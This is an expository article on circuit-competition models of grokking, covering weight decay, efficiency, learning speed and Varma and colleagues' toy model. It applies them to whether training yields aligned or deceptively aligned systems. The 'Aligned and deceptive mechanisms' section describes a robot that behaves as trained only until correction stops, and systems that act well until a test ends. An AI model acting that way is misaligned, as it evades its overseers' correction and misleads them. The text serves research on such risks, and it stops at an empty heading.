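# Circuit competition and efficiency models of which solution gradient descent converges to

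## Two solutions that fit the same training data

Circuit-competition models are theories of why a neural network learns one way of doing a task when several would fit its training data equally well. In these models, each way of doing the task is a mechanism inside the network, and the outcome depends on how soon training builds each mechanism and how large the network's weights must be to run it. Researchers developed these models to explain grokking, in which a network learns the rule behind a set of examples long after memorising them. The same reasoning might apply to the AI safety question of whether training produces a system that pursues its designers' goals or one that only acts as if it did.

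Suppose someone trains an image classifier on pictures in which every triangle is red and every square is blue. A network can get a perfect score by detecting either colour or shape, because both rules give the same label for every training picture. The rules give different labels for a blue triangle, which a colour detector would classify as a square and a shape detector as a triangle. Ajeya Cotra used a case of this kind in a 2021 guest post on the blog *Cold Takes*. She argued that a network that learns to detect colour when the programmer hoped for shape has not made a logical error, since both rules fit the data equally well.

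Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested this case in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. They trained networks on simple drawings of triangles, squares and ellipses in which colour, shape, size and orientation varied together, so that any one of the four predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on drawings in which the features no longer varied together. All three kinds of network relied more on colour than on the other features, over ten runs from different random starting weights. In two of the three, accuracy on the shape labels fell to one third, as expected from a network that uses only colour when there are three labels. When they instead labelled every combination of features by shape, the network learned to use shape, and a network that does so also fits the original training drawings.

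Image networks sometimes favour shape over colour, though Evan Hubinger says of this example in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that colour always wins. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reviews 2017 work by Ritter and colleagues, who found that previously trained image networks sorted new objects by shape rather than colour. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), one family of image networks developed internal representations that strongly favoured shape, even though colour remained the easiest feature for them to learn.

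Ease of learning can outweigh accuracy. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen gave a small network an easy feature that predicted the label with a reliability of 0.8 and a difficult one with a reliability of 0.9, and the network relied on the easy one. More data can move a network off such a shortcut. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues predict that the network switches to the complex feature once there is enough data for its better predictions to outweigh its extra complexity. When two features agree on every example, however, neither predicts better, and more examples of the same kind don't break the tie. Inductive bias is the term for whatever makes training favour one solution over another that fits the data equally well.

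### What training adjusts

A neural network is a long calculation whose results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training usually starts with random weights. A number called the loss measures how badly the network is doing. Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this thousands or millions of times, and no one specifies which rule the weights should implement.

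A classifier produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. An answer's probability is *e* raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all the answers. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over the training examples. If there are two possible answers and the correct one's logit is ahead by 2, the correct answer gets a probability of 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If the lead doubles to 4, the probability rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to about 0.02. So larger logits still reduce the loss after the network gets every training answer right, and larger logits usually come from larger weights.

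Weight decay pushes against this. It is a penalty that grows with the parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights (two weights of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5). Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the total loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}}(\theta) + \alpha \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

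Here θ is the set of all the weights, the first term is the cross-entropy loss, ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm, and α is a constant that sets how much the norm counts.

The norm of a network's weights is a different measure of simplicity from the number of weights. A hundred weights of 0.1 have a norm of 1, while two weights of 3 have a norm above 4, so a result about one measure does not carry over to the other without further argument. Scimeca and colleagues explained the success of colour by its low complexity, which they estimated by counting parameters. The smallest network of their chosen design that could learn the labels needed about 1,200 parameters for colour and 17,600 for shape.

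Varma and colleagues use "circuit" to mean an internal mechanism that maps inputs to logits. Other researchers often use the term for smaller parts of a network, but in these models a circuit is one whole way of doing the task, so a colour detector and a shape detector would be two circuits. The models also assume that one network can contain several circuits, each contributing to the final logits. Circuits can therefore vary in strength, and gradient descent can strengthen one while weakening another.

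### Grokking

The behaviour that these models were built to explain first appeared in networks trained on arithmetic. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in the missing entries of tables much like multiplication tables. Their tasks included addition modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 on reaching 97, and division modulo 97, which is the best-known example. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4, so it could learn about the numbers only from the equations in which they appeared.

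The table for division holds about 9,300 equations. Power and colleagues trained a network on a random half and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps of gradient descent. Accuracy on the test half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. For most of the period between about 1,000 and 100,000 steps, the loss on the test half increased.

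Grokking is the name for this late rise in test accuracy, long after training accuracy has become nearly perfect. The delay grows quickly as the training set shrinks. On a task that involved combining permutations, when the network had 25 to 30 per cent of the data, removing one percentage point lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 per cent. On one of the more complicated formulas, the networks never generalised within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

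Power and colleagues switched weight decay off for the division run to show how late generalisation can come. On the permutation task, weight decay more than halved the data needed for generalisation compared with most of the other training changes they tried. An explanation of grokking based on weight decay has to account for both results.

The network at the start of the flat stretch and the network at the end of training both answer the training equations correctly. The first relies on a memorising circuit, which stores the training answers and fails on new questions, while the second relies on a generalising circuit, which computes the rule behind the data and so answers new questions too. For addition, researchers know in detail what the generalising circuit does. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer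 transformer on addition modulo 113 with weight decay, using 30 per cent of all pairs of numbers as training data. Test accuracy rose after around 10,000 passes through the data. After training the network, they examined its internal computations to work out how it did the addition.

The generalizing solution treats the numbers as 113 evenly spaced points on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The network represents *a* by the sine and cosine of an angle proportional to *a*, and does the same for *b*. It then adds the angles, using trigonometric identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. For every candidate answer *c*, it subtracts the angle for *c* and takes the cosine of the result, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the correct sum. On one circle the margin is tiny, since the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998, so the network runs the calculation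 on five circles, each with its own frequency, which puts the numbers in a different order. The five cosines agree at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent.

"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" tracks the rotation circuit through training by removing its five frequencies from the network's output at each stage and measuring how much worse the network does on the training data. Up to about pass 1,400, the network was only memorising. From then until about pass 9,400, the rotation circuit grew steadily while performance on the test pairs stayed poor. Test performance then jumped as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Both circuits were therefore present in the same network for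 thousands of passes, which is a good part of the reason they are said to compete.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, also found grokking outside arithmetic, on tasks with images, language and molecules, though they had to induce it. Varma and colleagues explain the switch between solutions by efficiency, meaning the size of the logits a circuit produces for a given parameter norm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, presents grokking in the same terms.

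### Aligned and deceptive mechanisms

Training can underdetermine a system's goal, just as it can underdetermine the choice between colour and shape. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives the example of a lamp that, in training, always turns on ten seconds after a button is pressed and never turns on otherwise. A system that maximises button presses and a system that maximises lamplight will both press the button as often as they can, so an observer who sees only their behaviour cannot tell them apart.

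Neither of those systems is hiding anything. The same paper introduced the term deceptive alignment for a system that has some other goal, models what training rewards, and acts accordingly so that training will leave its goal alone. In the paper's example, a robot on a grid of nine squares is rewarded in training for reaching corner A, but it has acquired the goal of reaching corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and its designers will correct it only after the first two runs, which are for training. If the robot goes to B in the first run, the correction replaces its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, the designers don't correct it, and it can go to B in the remaining three.

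The example makes the large assumption that the robot knows all this. A system has a reason to be deceptively aligned only if it has a goal that extends beyond the current weight update, some model of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of correction will eventually end.

From here on, an aligned mechanism is one that behaves as intended in training because it pursues the intended goal, and a deceptive mechanism is one that behaves as intended only as a means to a different goal. Cotra compares the designer to an eight-year-old who has inherited a company and must hire an adult to run it. An applicant who wants to help and an applicant who wants to loot the company will give the same answers at the interview. Hubinger calls the two kinds of model "behaviorally indistinguishable during training". This is strictly true only if the deceptive model is competent, because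 one that sometimes pursues its own goal during training, or misjudges when training has ended, will score worse, and gradient descent will change it.

Redwood Research also notes, in describing its "behavioral selection model", that AI systems with quite different motivations can all behave in ways that score highly in training by reward. We therefore cannot tell from a high score alone which motivation produced it.

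The colour case had an easy remedy, since anyone can draw a blue triangle. The counterpart here is a situation in which the system no longer expects correction. This is hard to stage because a system that can recognise a test can behave well until the test ends. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a formal version of this problem: under stated assumptions, no finite set of behavioural tests can single out an aligned system if systems can respond to signs that they are being evaluated.

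Two mechanisms can differ internally yet produce the same logits on every training example. Their cross-entropy loss is then the same, so that term does not favour either one. The weight-decay term may still differ, because it depends on the norm of the weights and not on the outputs. The order in which training builds the mechanisms may also matter. Cotra observes that once gradient descent has found a perfect detector of redness, there is little further pressure to learn to detect shape.

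## How weight decay divides strength between circuits

In Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, two opposing forces act on every circuit, and the more efficient circuit is stronger when the forces balance.

The upward force comes from cross-entropy. The loss on a single training example is

$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{y\neq y^*}e^{\,o^{y}-o^{y^*}}\Bigr)$$

where $o^{y^*}$ is the logit of the correct answer and the sum runs over the wrong answers. If the network already gets the example right, every exponent is negative. Multiplying all the logits by the same number above 1 makes every exponent more negative, so the loss falls. This holds however confident the network already is, though the benefit shrinks roughly exponentially as the logits grow. The downward force comes from weight decay, which pushes weights down harder the larger they are.

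Some recent measurements fit this balance. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that the parameter norm when a network groks was about 63 with a weight decay of 0.3, 55 with 1 and 49 with 3. A tenfold increase in weight decay therefore lowered the norm by less than a quarter, which makes sense if a small drop in the logits restores much of the upward force. With weight decay at 3, the norm stayed within about one per cent across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to grok changed sevenfold. The norm at grokking seems to depend much more on the loss than on the speed of training.

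The norm also seems to affect grokking mainly through the scale of the logits. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) describes an experiment that held the norm at a high value, which delays grokking. Dividing the logits by a constant to restore their usual scale before computing the loss removed 83 and 89 per cent of the extra delay in two comparisons. With mean squared error, a loss that gives each output a fixed target, the norm had about half as much effect, and not through the logits. The account of two forces therefore needs checking before it is applied to other losses.

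Varma and colleagues give three conditions that together suffice for grokking. The task must allow both a memorising and a generalising circuit that do well in training, the generalising circuit must be more efficient, and gradient descent must learn it more slowly. The memorising circuit therefore brings the training loss down first. Once the generalising circuit has been learned, gradient descent can lower the loss further by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit, because the generalising circuit produces the same logits with less parameter norm. Test accuracy rises as this happens. The shift depends on the generalising circuit being more efficient, and it is delayed because that circuit is slower to learn.

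### The toy model

To check that these conditions are sufficient, Varma and colleagues built a model simple enough to solve. Each circuit $C_i$ is a fixed table of logits, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the tables, $\sum_i w_iC_i$. Training changes only the weights $w_i$, which are never negative. (Each $w_i$ is the strength of a whole circuit, not a parameter inside the network.) At weight 1, all the tables have the same average logit, and $P_i$ is the parameter norm that circuit $i$ needs at that strength, so a lower $P_i$ means a more efficient circuit.

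It would be more natural to define efficiency as logits divided by norm, but that ratio generally changes as a circuit grows. Suppose a network has κ layers of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise, and has no constant terms. Multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output of the first layer by $c$, of the second by $c^2$, and of the last by $c^\kappa$. To multiply the logits by $w$, it is therefore enough to multiply every weight by $w^{1/\kappa}$, which raises the norm from $P$ to $w^{1/\kappa}P$. In a network with three layers, doubling the logits takes only 26 per cent more norm. Varma and colleagues borrow this relation for their circuits and allow κ to be any positive number. The total loss becomes

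$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}}\Bigl(\sum_i w_iC_i\Bigr)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i\bigl(w_i^{1/\kappa}P_i\bigr)^2$$

The penalty adds up the circuits' squared norms as if no two circuits shared any weights. Varma called this assumption "completely unrealistic" in an interview on the podcast *AXRP* (Filan, 2024), but defended the model, saying it makes good predictions.

The formula also gives every circuit the same κ. This is a substantial assumption, because it guarantees that the more efficient of two circuits is more efficient at every strength. If one circuit had κ = 2 and a norm of 1 while another had κ = 4 and a norm of 1.5, the first would need less norm at low strengths, but the second would need less at strengths above about 5. Whether a shallow or a deep mechanism is more efficient could then depend on how confident training makes the network.

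The simulation had 113 possible answers. On the test data, the generalising table gave the right answers and the memorising table gave wrong answers with high confidence. Varma and colleagues set the norms to 1 for the generalising circuit and 2 for the memorising circuit, with κ = 1.2. They made the generalising circuit slow to learn by writing each weight as a product of two smaller adjustable numbers. The generalising circuit grew noticeably only by about step 2,500, then took over from the memorising circuit. The total norm fell, and the test loss came down late, as in grokking. Raising the generalising circuit's norm to 4 left the test loss high. When both circuits learned equally quickly, the test loss fell along with the training loss.

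The simulation shows that the three conditions can produce grokking, but Varma and colleagues did not intend it to predict how a real network trains. They chose many of its details to keep the mathematics simple, and the choice of κ has a large effect.

### Where the loss is lowest

Theorem D.4 in their paper gives the weights at the lowest possible loss. It assumes that all the circuits produce identical logits on the training data. One can then take some weight from one circuit and give the same amount to another without changing any training logit, so cross-entropy depends only on the total weight. That leaves the problem of dividing a fixed total so that the penalty is as small as possible. Apart from a constant factor, the penalty is

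$$\sum_i P_i^2\,w_i^{2/\kappa}$$

If κ is above 2, the exponent is below 1, and each further unit of weight on a circuit adds less to the penalty than the one before, so concentrating the total weight gives a lower penalty than spreading it. With κ = 3, two circuits of norm 1 with a weight of 4 each incur a penalty of about 5.04, while one such circuit with a weight of 8 incurs a penalty of 4. The penalty is lowest when the most efficient circuit has all the weight and every less efficient circuit has exactly zero. If κ is exactly 2, each unit of weight on circuit $i$ adds $P_i^2$ to the penalty however much weight the circuit already has, and again the most efficient circuit gets all the weight.

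If κ is below 2, each further unit costs more than the one before, and the first sliver of weight on any circuit costs almost nothing. Leaving a circuit at zero is therefore wasteful, however inefficient it is. The penalty is smallest when moving a little weight between any two circuits would make no difference, which means that the next bit of weight costs the same on all of them. That cost is proportional to $P_i^2w_i^{2/\kappa-1}$, so

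$$P_i^2\,w_i^{(2-\kappa)/\kappa}=\text{constant},\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad w_i\propto P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

With the simulation's value of κ = 1.2, the exponent is −2.4/0.8, or −3. Norms of 1 and 2 then give weights in the ratio of 1 to 1/8, so the generalising circuit is eight times as strong as the memorising circuit. Keeping the memorising circuit reduces the penalty only slightly. For a total weight of 1, the penalty is 0.92 with this split and 1 if the generalising circuit has all the weight, compared with 1.57 for an even split. The memorising circuit also does little harm to test performance. With the simulation's penalty strength of α = 0.005, the total weight at the minimum is about 8.8, of which the memorising circuit has about 1. The generalising circuit therefore dominates the output on the test data, where cross-entropy is about 0.04, against 0.02 on the training data.

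The split depends heavily on κ, especially when the two circuits have similar norms:

| κ | Ratio of weights, norms 1 and 2 | Ratio of weights, norms 1 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1.2 | 8 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 64 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 1.8 | 262,144 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |
| 2 or more | all to the more efficient | all to the more efficient |

A circuit that needs 10 per cent more norm than its rival would be nearly as strong at κ = 1.2 and would vanish at κ = 2. Varma explained in the interview with Filan that the change comes at 2 because the penalty grows as the square of the norm, so concentrating on one circuit is worthwhile only if the logits grow at least that fast.

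In the ReLU network, κ is the number of layers, so any network with two or more layers should give all the strength to one circuit. No ReLU network of this kind has a κ of 1.2. That value could still be right for the transformers in which researchers study grokking, because transformers have connections that skip layers and their logits don't scale as neatly. But the other circuit survives in the model because κ was set to 1.2, not because of the argument about layers.

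### What training reaches

The theorem describes the global minimum, the point with the lowest loss. Gradient descent only moves downhill from where it starts, so it can stop at a local minimum, a point lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. Varma told Filan that the model is mostly about the steady state and explains much less about how the circuits change before they reach it.

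Varma and colleagues found a gap of this kind in their own networks. In one set of experiments on modular addition, they started some networks from the weights of a network that had already generalised and others from random weights. The networks that started from the generalising solution ended with a lower training loss in every run, so training from random weights had not reached a better solution that existed.

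Their simulation may contain another example. They report that the generalising circuit never grew when it had a norm of 4 and the memorising circuit had a norm of 2. But by the theorem, with κ = 1.2, the generalising circuit should still have a ninth of the total weight at the minimum, even though it is less efficient. If it literally never grew, the run stopped short of the minimum.

*Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) analyses a related failure in networks trained on mean squared error. When the initial weights are small, training can approach a solution in which some neurons do nothing. This solution is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions, because a small change that used the idle neurons would reduce the norm without increasing the error. The result doesn't depend on the network being narrow, so a larger network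 would not necessarily avoid the problem.

### The barrier at zero weight

When κ is above 2, the toy loss itself puts an obstacle in the way of a circuit that arrives late. Varma and colleagues do not draw this consequence, and the derivation that follows is not theirs. The slope of the penalty, meaning the rate at which it rises as circuit $i$ gains weight, is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\left[\frac{\alpha}{2}P_i^2w_i^{2/\kappa}\right]=\frac{\alpha}{\kappa}\,P_i^2\,w_i^{2/\kappa-1}$$

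For κ above 2 the last exponent is negative, so the penalty's slope becomes infinite as the weight approaches zero. The slope of cross-entropy stays finite, since in the toy model an extra unit of weight can never reduce cross-entropy by more than one unit. At a small enough weight, the penalty's slope is therefore larger, and gradient descent pushes the circuit back to zero. A more efficient circuit has a lower $P_i$ and can grow from a smaller starting weight, but any circuit with a norm above zero is still pushed back if its weight starts close enough to zero.

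The slope is infinite only because strength is measured by the logits, but the obstacle remains when strength is measured by the underlying network weights. Multiplying those weights by $c$ scales the penalty by $c^2$ and the logits by $c^\kappa$. With $\kappa = 3$ and $c = 0.1$, a circuit incurs a hundredth of its full penalty but supplies only a thousandth of its full logits. Shrinking it further reduces the logits it supplies per unit of penalty.

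We can also calculate how much weight the new circuit needs before weight decay favors it. Suppose κ = 3, the established circuit has norm 2, the new circuit has norm 1, and their total weight is fixed. Moving a little weight to the new circuit reduces the penalty only if it already has more than 1/64 of the established circuit's weight. Below that threshold, moving a little weight away from the new circuit reduces the penalty, even though moving all the weight to it would reduce the penalty far more. With κ = 4, the threshold is 1/16.

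The barrier is much lower early in training. Before the network has learned anything, the slope of cross-entropy is close to 1. With κ = 3 and the simulation's penalty strength, a new circuit would then need a weight of only about five billionths to grow. Once the memorising circuit has settled, it would need about 0.16. So a circuit that could have grown at the start may be unable to grow later, when the training loss is low. When κ is 2 or less, there is no barrier, and a more efficient circuit can grow from zero at any time. The simulation could start both circuits at zero weight because κ was 1.2.

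Mathematicians have proved something similar for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU units and so amount to a single matrix. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, use the fact that weight decay on a linear network with $L$ layers acts on this matrix as a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_i s_i^{2/L}$$

Each $s_i$ is the strength of one independent component of the matrix. This is the toy model's penalty with κ = $L$ and equally efficient circuits. With two layers, gradient descent almost surely reaches a global minimum, but with more than two there can be several local minima with different numbers of active components. A weak enough component decays to zero because weight decay shrinks it faster than fitting the data strengthens it.

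Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, found the same dividing line at the point where every weight is zero. With one hidden layer (two layers of weights), that point is either a saddle point or the global minimum. With two or more hidden layers, it is always a local minimum, even when nonzero weights would give a lower loss.

Random noise may not help a circuit over the barrier. Wang and Jacot studied stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a random part of the data, on filling in the missing entries of a matrix. They proved that, with a small enough learning rate and weight decay, the noise can switch components off but has no chance of switching them back on. This is useful in their task because the solution with fewer components is the one that generalises. In one run on a two-by-two matrix, a three-layer network lost its second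 component at around step 2,000, and only the copies that branched off after that filled in the missing entry correctly.

In that case, the network generalises late without having to start a new circuit. The barrier would matter more where the efficient solution needs components that the network does not yet have. Wang and Jacot also warn that the wait for a jump can be extremely long.

Grokking shows that real networks can get past whatever barrier exists. In the network that Nanda and colleagues examined, the rotation circuit grew for thousands of passes after the network had memorised the training data. In such a network, κ may in effect be no higher than 2, or the circuit may start above the threshold. In the interview, Varma said the most plausible idea he had heard was that a network's random starting weights already contain very weak versions of the circuits it later learns. We can't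 tell from the toy model whether such a version would be strong enough to exceed the threshold, because nobody has measured these circuits in the model's units.

### What depends on the power law

All of these figures assume a power law, in which a circuit's norm grows as $w^{1/\kappa}$. Varma and colleagues initially expected real circuits to follow it, but one of the paper's authors later wrote that almost all the evidence they gathered seemed to falsify it. He wrote "seemed" because the team had isolated memorisation by training networks on random labels, and such a network may not store its answers in the same way as the memorising circuit in a network that later groks.

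Some conclusions depend less on the power law than others. Suppose circuit $i$ incurs a penalty of $P_i^2f(w_i)$, where $f$ is any function that increases with the weight. If the less efficient of two circuits had more weight, swapping their weights would reduce the penalty and leave cross-entropy unchanged. The more efficient circuit therefore has at least as much weight at the minimum, for any such $f$. Whether the less efficient circuit keeps any weight depends on whether the penalty for each additional unit of weight falls or rises as a circuit grows. The 8 to 1 ratio and the barrier thresholds depend on the power law itself.

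The swap still requires the two circuits to produce identical logits on the training data, which real circuits probably don't. In the toy model, test accuracy should jump from 0 to 100 per cent as soon as the generalising circuit becomes stronger than the memorising circuit. Varma told Filan that in practice it passes through intermediate values, because the generalising circuit is more confident about some examples than others. If one circuit is confident about examples where the other is less so, keeping both may give a lower loss than keeping only the more efficient one, even when κ is above 2.

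A real network can also change its circuits, while the toy model can only scale fixed tables. Varma pointed out that under weight decay, adding a second copy of a circuit can take less norm than scaling up the first. In the toy model this is true only when κ is below 2. With κ = 1.2, doubling a circuit's logits by scaling multiplies its penalty by about 3.2, whereas adding a copy multiplies it by 2. With κ = 3, scaling multiplies the penalty by only about 1.6, so adding a copy would take more norm. In the range of κ where the losing circuit can survive under the theorem, a circuit's strength could therefore also depend on how many copies of it the network has room for, which its norm $P_i$ does not measure.

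## Why the generalising circuit comes late, and what favours it without weight decay

Efficiency determines the relative strength of circuits once training has settled, but it doesn't explain why a network memorises first. Varma and colleagues attribute the order to learning speed, which is how quickly gradient descent strengthens a circuit. They treat learning speed as separate from efficiency, so a circuit can need little parameter norm and still be slow to learn.

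This separation isn't obvious, because in the simplest case an efficient circuit would also be a fast one. Suppose a circuit already exists in weak form and grows only by scaling up all its weights together. Let the pull, $g$, be the rate at which cross-entropy falls as the circuit's weight $w_i$ rises. If gradient descent acts on the underlying network weights, the toy model's power law gives a growth rate of

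$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=\frac{\kappa^2\,g\,w_i^{\,2-2/\kappa}}{P_i^2}$$

This formula follows from how Varma and colleagues relate logits to norm, though they don't give it themselves. At equal strength, a circuit with a norm of 1 would grow four times as fast as one with a norm of 2. If nothing else mattered, efficient circuits would come first and there would be no grokking. A generalising circuit must therefore be slow for some other reason, such as a weaker start or parts that are useless until they fit together.

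### A weight made of two factors

Varma and colleagues slow a circuit's learning by making its weight a product of two factors, $w=uv$, a device they credit to Jermyn and Shlegeris. Changing $u$ has little effect on the product while $v$ is small, and vice versa, so each factor grows only as fast as the other is large:

$$\frac{du}{dt}=g\,v,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=g\,u$$

In their simulation, the memorising circuit starts with factors of 0 and 1, and the generalising circuit with factors of 0 and 0.005. Both products are zero, so neither circuit affects the output at first. If the pull is constant, a circuit that starts with factors of 0 and $b$ has a weight of

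$$w(t)=\frac{b^2}{2}\sinh(2gt)$$

Here sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which rises almost linearly at first and then exponentially. The initial growth rate is $b^2g$, which is $g$ for the memorising circuit and $0.000025g$ for the generalising circuit. The generalising circuit therefore initially grows 40,000 times more slowly.

The exponential phase makes up most of this difference. With a pull of 1, the memorising circuit reaches a weight of 1 after 0.7 units of time and the generalising circuit after 6.0, only about eight times as long. Making the generalising circuit's starting factor another hundred times smaller would add just 4.6 units.

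The delay in the simulation is longer because the pull isn't constant. A unit of time is 100 steps at the simulation's learning rate, so a constant pull would bring the generalising circuit to a weight of 1 by about step 600. Instead, it grew noticeably only by about step 2,500, because the memorising circuit had already reduced the loss. With the simulation's settings, this cuts the pull to roughly a tenth of its starting value. A circuit learned early can therefore delay a later one by removing most of the gradient.

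Real mechanisms may have more than two parts that work only in combination, which can make the delay much longer. Suppose every factor starts at 0.005 and the pull is 1. Two factors take 5.3 units of time to reach 1, but three take 199, because each factor's growth depends on two other small factors instead of one. The rotation circuit that Nanda and colleagues found has to place numbers on circles, combine their angles and read off an answer, and a network gains little from any of these steps without the rest. This can't be the whole explanation, since memorised answers pass through the same layers. Varma and colleagues list the slowness of generalising circuits as an open question.

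They report that the rotation circuit typically ends up using the frequencies that were strongest in the random starting weights. We would expect this if a component's growth depends on how much of it already exists.

The generalising circuit can also be well developed before test performance improves. In one run that Varma and colleagues chose at random, training accuracy was perfect by step 200. By about step 1,500 the generalising circuit was contributing more to the correct logit than the memorising circuit, but the test loss began to fall only around step 3,500. Their measure tends to overestimate the generalising circuit's contribution, so it may have overtaken the memorising circuit somewhat later. Even so, part of the delay in grokking seems to be the time needed to overcome and remove the memorising circuit's wrong answers.

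### Changing one condition at a time

The three simulation runs differed only in the generalising circuit's norm and starting factors. The memorising circuit always had a norm of 2 and starting factors of 0 and 1.

| Simulation | Norm of generalising circuit | Its starting factors | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions met | 1 | 0 and 0.005 | Falls long after training loss |
| Generalising circuit less efficient | 4 | 0 and 0.005 | Stays high |
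| Equal learning speeds | 1 | 0 and 1 | Falls with training loss |

With equal speeds, the generalising circuit was at least as strong as the memorising circuit throughout the run, so there was no memorising phase. All three runs used weight decay, so they don't test what would happen without it.

### Measuring the two speeds in real networks

In the simulation, the experimenters choose the learning speeds. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured these speeds in small transformers of different sizes to test whether the speeds would show which models grok. Their main task was division modulo a prime, with half of all the equations as training data.

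They measured generalisation time as the number of passes through the training data before a network reached 99 per cent accuracy on the test equations. To measure memorisation time, they trained the same kind of network on random labels, which follow no rule, and counted the passes before it reached 99 per cent training accuracy. The random dataset contained as much information as the division labels would if they followed no rule. They used ten random seeds for each combination of model size and prime.

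The smallest networks learned neither the training nor the test equations. Somewhat larger ones generalised with no delay, and only networks above a second size threshold grokked. Storage capacity didn't explain that second threshold. Song and Ye estimated that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so some of the networks that generalised straight away had ample room to memorise the training set.

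The memorisation times suggest why. The curve fitted to them gives about 3,100 passes to memorise a dataset that would fill half of a network's capacity, and about 37 for one that would fill a tenth. The generalisation time falls much less steeply, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. A small network can therefore find the rule before it memorises the data, while a large one memorises first.

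Song and Ye predicted that grokking would begin at the model size where the two times cross. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, but grokking consistently began at a smaller size than predicted, typically 32 per cent below the crossing. The crossing predicted the observed sizes better than either the prime alone or the size at which a network's capacity matches the dataset, although ten points are few for comparing predictors.

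This is good evidence that the order of learning matters, with some qualifications. Song and Ye count any delay as grokking if it appears in all ten runs, and in many of the networks they count, the shortest delay was five passes or fewer. They also take generalisation time from the same test-accuracy curve as the delay it helps to predict. Finally, they measured training accuracy while dropout was randomly disabling parts of the network. When it was measured with dropout off, memorisation appeared two to fourteen times faster, which would move the crossing to smaller models.

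They then extended their fitted curves to larger primes. The curves stop crossing at a prime of about 168, with a 95 per cent interval from 149 to 193, so no network of any size should grok consistently beyond that point. The results roughly matched this prediction. Five model sizes still grokked in every run at primes of 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199.

The explanation based on the fitted curves may still be wrong. When Song and Ye measured the two times directly at six primes from 173 to 197, they found crossings at all six. For 197 the crossing was at about 12 million parameters, but the largest network in their ten-run test had about 10 million, so consistent grokking might begin at sizes they didn't try. Another prediction did better. Grokking should return at 197 with less training data, because there is less to memorise, and it did, at about 760,000 parameters with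 40 per cent of the data and 110,000 with 25 per cent.

### The toy model without weight decay

Power and colleagues' best-known division run had no weight decay and still grokked. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation.

In the factor model without weight decay, the same pull always acts on both circuits, because they produce the same logits on the training data. Every step then changes their factors in the same proportion, so the memorising circuit stays exactly 40,000 times as strong as the generalising one, however long training lasts. With weight decay, the penalty on the memorising circuit grows until it cancels the pull. The penalty on the tiny generalising circuit is negligible, so only that circuit keeps growing exponentially. In this model, weight decay is therefore needed both for the generalising circuit to emerge and for it to overtake the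 memorising one.

This result is weaker evidence about real networks than it seems, because the norms $P_i$ enter the toy model only through the penalty. Switching off the penalty removes efficiency from the model. In a real network, efficiency can still affect how much the logits change when the weights change, as in the growth formula at the start of this section.

Varma and colleagues reply that at least one other effect probably favours the generalising circuit, as weight decay does, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of the two. That would explain why reducing weight decay slows grokking but doesn't eliminate it. One candidate they suggest is the implicit regularisation of gradient descent, its tendency to converge to some solutions rather than others even when the loss contains no penalty.

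Lyu and Li showed in 2019 that when a network's outputs scale as a power of its weights, gradient descent tends towards a large margin. The margin is the correct logit's lead over the next-highest logit on the hardest training example, adjusted for the parameter norm. A large margin for a given norm is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency, so the preference for efficient circuits may survive without weight decay. It would act slowly, though, because the gradients shrink as the network becomes more confident.

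### Rounding errors in the softmax

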